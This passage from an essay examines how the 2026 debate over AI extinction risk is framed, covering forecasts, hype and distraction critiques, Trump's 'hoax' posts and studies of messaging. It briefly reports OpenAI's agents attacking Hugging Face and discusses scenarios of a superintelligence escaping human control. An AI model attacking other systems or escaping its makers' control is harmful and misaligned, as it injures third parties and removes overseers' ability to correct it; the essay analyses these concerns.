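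The estimates are also a flawed guide to policy because they already include a guess about what governments will do. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a minister concludes from their low estimates that no rules are needed, those estimates will no longer apply. Forecasters could avoid this by giving separate probabilities for a world with a certain law and a world without it, as the panel did for slow and rapid progress.

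Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One participant wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same policy.

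## How is the debate usually framed?

People who give the same probability of disaster can still want opposite policies, because they disagree about what kind of problem AI is. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who is to blame and what should be done. For example, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the attack as a reason to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommended an article that rejects the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". A lawyer might see the attack as ordinary negligence by a company that should pay for the damage.

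| Frame | What it assumes | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A danger like pandemics and nuclear war | AI could kill on that scale, and governments can reduce the risk | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from stories, not from the technology | Whether the technical argument works without the stories |
| Industry hype | Warnings bring companies money or favourable rules | Investors' reactions, lobbying records, what staff write in private |
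| A distraction | Attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms | Experiments on opinion; how lawmakers and funders spend time and money |
| A secular apocalypse | The forecast follows a religious pattern | Whether believers change their minds when predictions fail |
| A portrait of capitalism | Executives expect machines to behave like their own companies | Whether systems with other purposes also seek resources |
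| A race with China | Slowing down would cost America more than it gained in safety | Whether China would accept limits, and whether the winner could control what it built |

### Nuclear war and marching robots

The 2023 statement compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and many researchers and campaigners still make that comparison. It suggests both how serious the danger is and how to respond, since governments already have treaties, inspectors and health agencies for the other two. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

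The usual reply is that diseases and nuclear bombs have killed people, while superintelligence doesn't exist. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this difference also matters for persuasion. When the television film *The Day After* depicted a nuclear war in 1983, American viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of a disaster caused by AI.

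Critics who call the danger science fiction often criticize the version shown in films. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that today's tools share little with the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). President Trump went much further in a post on 14 September 2026, calling the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reprinted the post.

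But Hubinger's warning the week before was about AI that builds smarter AI, and he didn't mention marching robots, so refuting the film doesn't refute his argument. The criticism works better against people who do argue from films, and against news outlets that illustrate AI stories with the Terminator.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Richard Seymour thinks warnings about extinction help AI companies raise money. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

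Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and leading critic of the industry, adds a legal motive. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it.

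David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, uses the same phrase from the opposite political side. In November, Amodei proposed a law to require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Gebru wants the companies to answer for the harm they do, while Sacks works for a president who opposes strict regulation.

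In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues more broadly that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks the real counter-argument concerns this framing rather than the probabilities. He quotes Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

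Ball and Bender are right that training a language model doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction, or on how governments would respond to a crisis. Journalists should have asked Hubinger how he arrived at his estimate. But criticism of the framing can't show that the estimate is wrong unless someone also finds a faulty step in the argument. The argument is also older than the AI industry. I. J. Good came to fear extinction in the 1990s, when he had no AI company to promote.

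AI companies would have trouble sounding sincere about the risks even if they were. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI development, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing. But the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance, so they may know something that outsiders don't. Because outsiders can't check it, they have to rely on the people whose motives they doubt.

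There is weak evidence from the stock market against the idea that warnings are mainly a way to attract money. ABC News reported that share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips. The evidence is weak because it covers one morning and investors were reacting to a possible slowdown. A company that warned of extinction but promised to keep building might still attract them.

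Trump raised a good question about the hype theory, though he meant it as an attack on the executives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser's charge of regulatory capture implies the opposite, that the rules would protect the biggest companies. Both can't be true of the same law, and finding out which is true requires reading the law. A licence that costs millions of dollars would keep small rivals out, while making developers pay for everything their agents break would probably cost the largest companies most.

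### Judging the speaker and judging the claim

After Coxon's posts spread, some people made false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and others called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, defended him against these attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), although he thinks Coxon's extinction scenario is absurd. In Marcus's view, Coxon could testify about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but his job gave him much less authority on whether they were right.

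A speaker's motives affect how much weight to give their testimony, but not whether the claim is true. This also applies to people who offer reassurance. Tobacco companies protected their sales by denying that smoking caused cancer long after their own scientists had evidence that it did. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks of AI overblown, is the head of Nvidia, and a slowdown would make its chips harder to sell. Trump had political reasons to agree with him. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president sees the AI boom as *his* boom and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

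Critics of both kinds also have books to sell. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* comes first on Bender and colleagues' reading list for people made anxious by the warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a bestseller predicting human extinction. That is a poor reason to reject either book. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic may profit from them should also discount Huang's reassurance, and then look at the evidence.

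Testimony deserves more trust when the speaker has given something up to offer it. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon gave up his job. Their decisions make it more likely that they mean what they say, though people are often wrong about things they sincerely believe.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

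Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies are in effect saying "look over here" to distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi develops this into a theory that divides the risks of AI into observable ones, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He thinks treating them alike wastes money, gives large companies an excuse to escape other laws, and persuades the public to accept present harms to avoid a future apocalypse.

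His division isn't strict, because the "observable" column includes a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are at risk. As evidence that progress is slowing, he points out that models' yearly gains on a knowledge test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed AI recursively improving itself. METR's study of Anthropic a year later found that people still direct the work, so this isn't the autonomous self-improvement he had in mind, but it is no longer fair to say there is nothing to observe.

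The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening headlines about AI distract the public from its present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

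Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. The present harms still concerned them much more. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that the public debate shouldn't be a choice between present harms and future catastrophe.

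This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worry about extinction uses it up. But participants read only a few headlines, and months of news coverage might affect them differently. The experiments also can't test the version based on limited time and money. A senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence can't spend the same hour on biased hiring software, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both causes. To test that version, researchers would have to study budgets, hearings and front pages.

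### Which messages move people?

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction want to talk about its present harms instead, because they think this will win more support. Trippenbach and colleagues, advocates who share this fear and want the public to demand stricter rules, suspect that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers unlike any they have experienced.

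An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Those about extinction came last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows which ones they prefer but not how persuasive each one is. The extinction messages could have finished last and still persuaded many people. Three messages are also a weak basis for judging a whole theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than calling a member of Congress.

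Another reason Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction warnings don't mobilise people was that hardly anyone searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. Ten months after their paper appeared, Coxon's posts reached a huge audience. The posts may not have led people to act, but the paper's claim that the public ignores such warnings is out of date.

These campaigners hope that concern about jobs will lead to rules that also protect people from extinction, whereas critics worry that talk of extinction crowds out concern about jobs. The campaigners' strategy may work, but somebody who signs a petition to protect jobs deserves to know if its organisers mainly want to stop a superintelligence.

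### Apocalypse and capitalism

Other critics explain the fear by its resemblance to religious prophecy. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular writers on robotics and AI had adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised a sudden break in history, an escape from the weak human body and a new world. Most of the prophecies Geraci studied were hopeful, whereas forecasts of extinction predict the break without the salvation. Bender and colleagues describe believers in these forecasts as thinking they are building "a machine god, possibly a malevolent one".

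Predictions of extinction by AI do resemble religious prophecies, but that may not matter. A full-scale nuclear war would also resemble the end of the world in the Book of Revelation, and nuclear missiles are real. Worried researchers also differ from most prophets in wanting to prevent what they predict. The comparison is more useful as a warning about how researchers might behave. Religious groups have often set a date for the end, watched it pass and set another. If AI researchers keep moving their dates without becoming less confident, Geraci's explanation will look more plausible. Hubinger's ten-year limit makes this easier to check, but he said only that the risk was more than 10%, and survival until 2036 would be weak evidence against a risk of, say, 15%.

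Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, attributes the fear of superintelligence to business culture. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this machine behaved just like a technology company, which pursues growth whatever the consequences and lacks the insight to ask whether it should. He wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

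Chiang's comparison makes the scenario more plausible, though he may well be right about why executives find it so easy to imagine. If companies pursue profit without regard for the damage, they are already an example of misalignment, and they are also training the most powerful AI systems. People outside capitalism seek resources too. Soviet factory managers hoarded materials and labour because these helped them meet their production targets, much as instrumental convergence would predict.

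### Trump and the race with China

On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His main argument against slowing down was the race with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just rejected that argument, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

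The race frame assumes, without arguing for it, that the winner could control what it had built. If a superintelligence would escape any maker's control, it hardly matters whether the maker is American or Chinese. It is also doubtful that China was pleased, since the headline of Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) described both Europe and China as fretting about AI. If the danger is small, however, falling behind a rival could be a serious loss, and a country that slows down alone takes that risk whatever its rival says. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and eventually agreed to limits that each side could verify.

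Trump soon changed his tone, announcing on 29 September that he and the heads of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early November he was open to guardrails and said the risks could be managed, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

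Trump's policy changed much less than his words. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, that he rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. In the posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. On 19 November, he warned against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Days earlier, his government had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Throughout the autumn, he accepted restrictions that fitted the race with China and opposed those that might slow American companies.

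His remarks about a "hoax" and "guardrails" are not evidence about superintelligence. AI had become a political liability by September, so he may have been responding to voters rather than to anything he had learned about the technology.

The reactions of autumn 2026 didn't divide neatly into left and right. The Nation and Jacobin, both on the left, took opposite positions within two days of each other. Jacobin and Trump both dismissed the warnings, Jacobin because it distrusts AI companies and Trump because he wants them to build faster. Bender and colleagues complained of "Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" on the worried side, named after the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders.

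### Taking the arguments apart

Frames group whole arguments together, which makes it hard to see exactly where people disagree. Koçak and colleagues split podcast arguments into individual premises, including some that the speakers never stated. Two language models separately analysed each guest's remarks, and a third compared their results with the source. The method sorts premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causes and values, and leaves out the speakers' motives.

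LeCun's case for optimism depends on AI improving gradually. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing permanent control over AI would be like keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He assumes, without saying so, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

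Both arguments have gaps. LeCun's defences might fail if one system improved so fast that the others couldn't keep up. Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety, which is also true of airlines and doesn't make disaster likely. He also needs his premise that people would get no second chance, which would make even a rare failure intolerable.

The two men agree about what AI can do now, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether new abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure. Arguments about people's commercial motives or the influence of films wouldn't settle either question.

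Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in the podcasts relied on at least one unstated premise. The models inferred these premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, which may make some arguments look tidier than they were. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

On this podcast, optimists and pessimists about extinction usually contradict each other. Their conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs the models compared, compared with 26% for AI companionship. Many people who argue about companionship are answering different questions, such as whether a chatbot relieves loneliness and whether it can be a real friend.

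Koçak and colleagues warn that the dispute over extinction could become a conflict of identity and values, which evidence would do much less to resolve. Trump's posts pushed it in that direction. Basu points out that Trump listed fear of AI as a hoax alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. In YouGov's September polling, liberals were far more worried than conservatives that AI would wipe out humanity.
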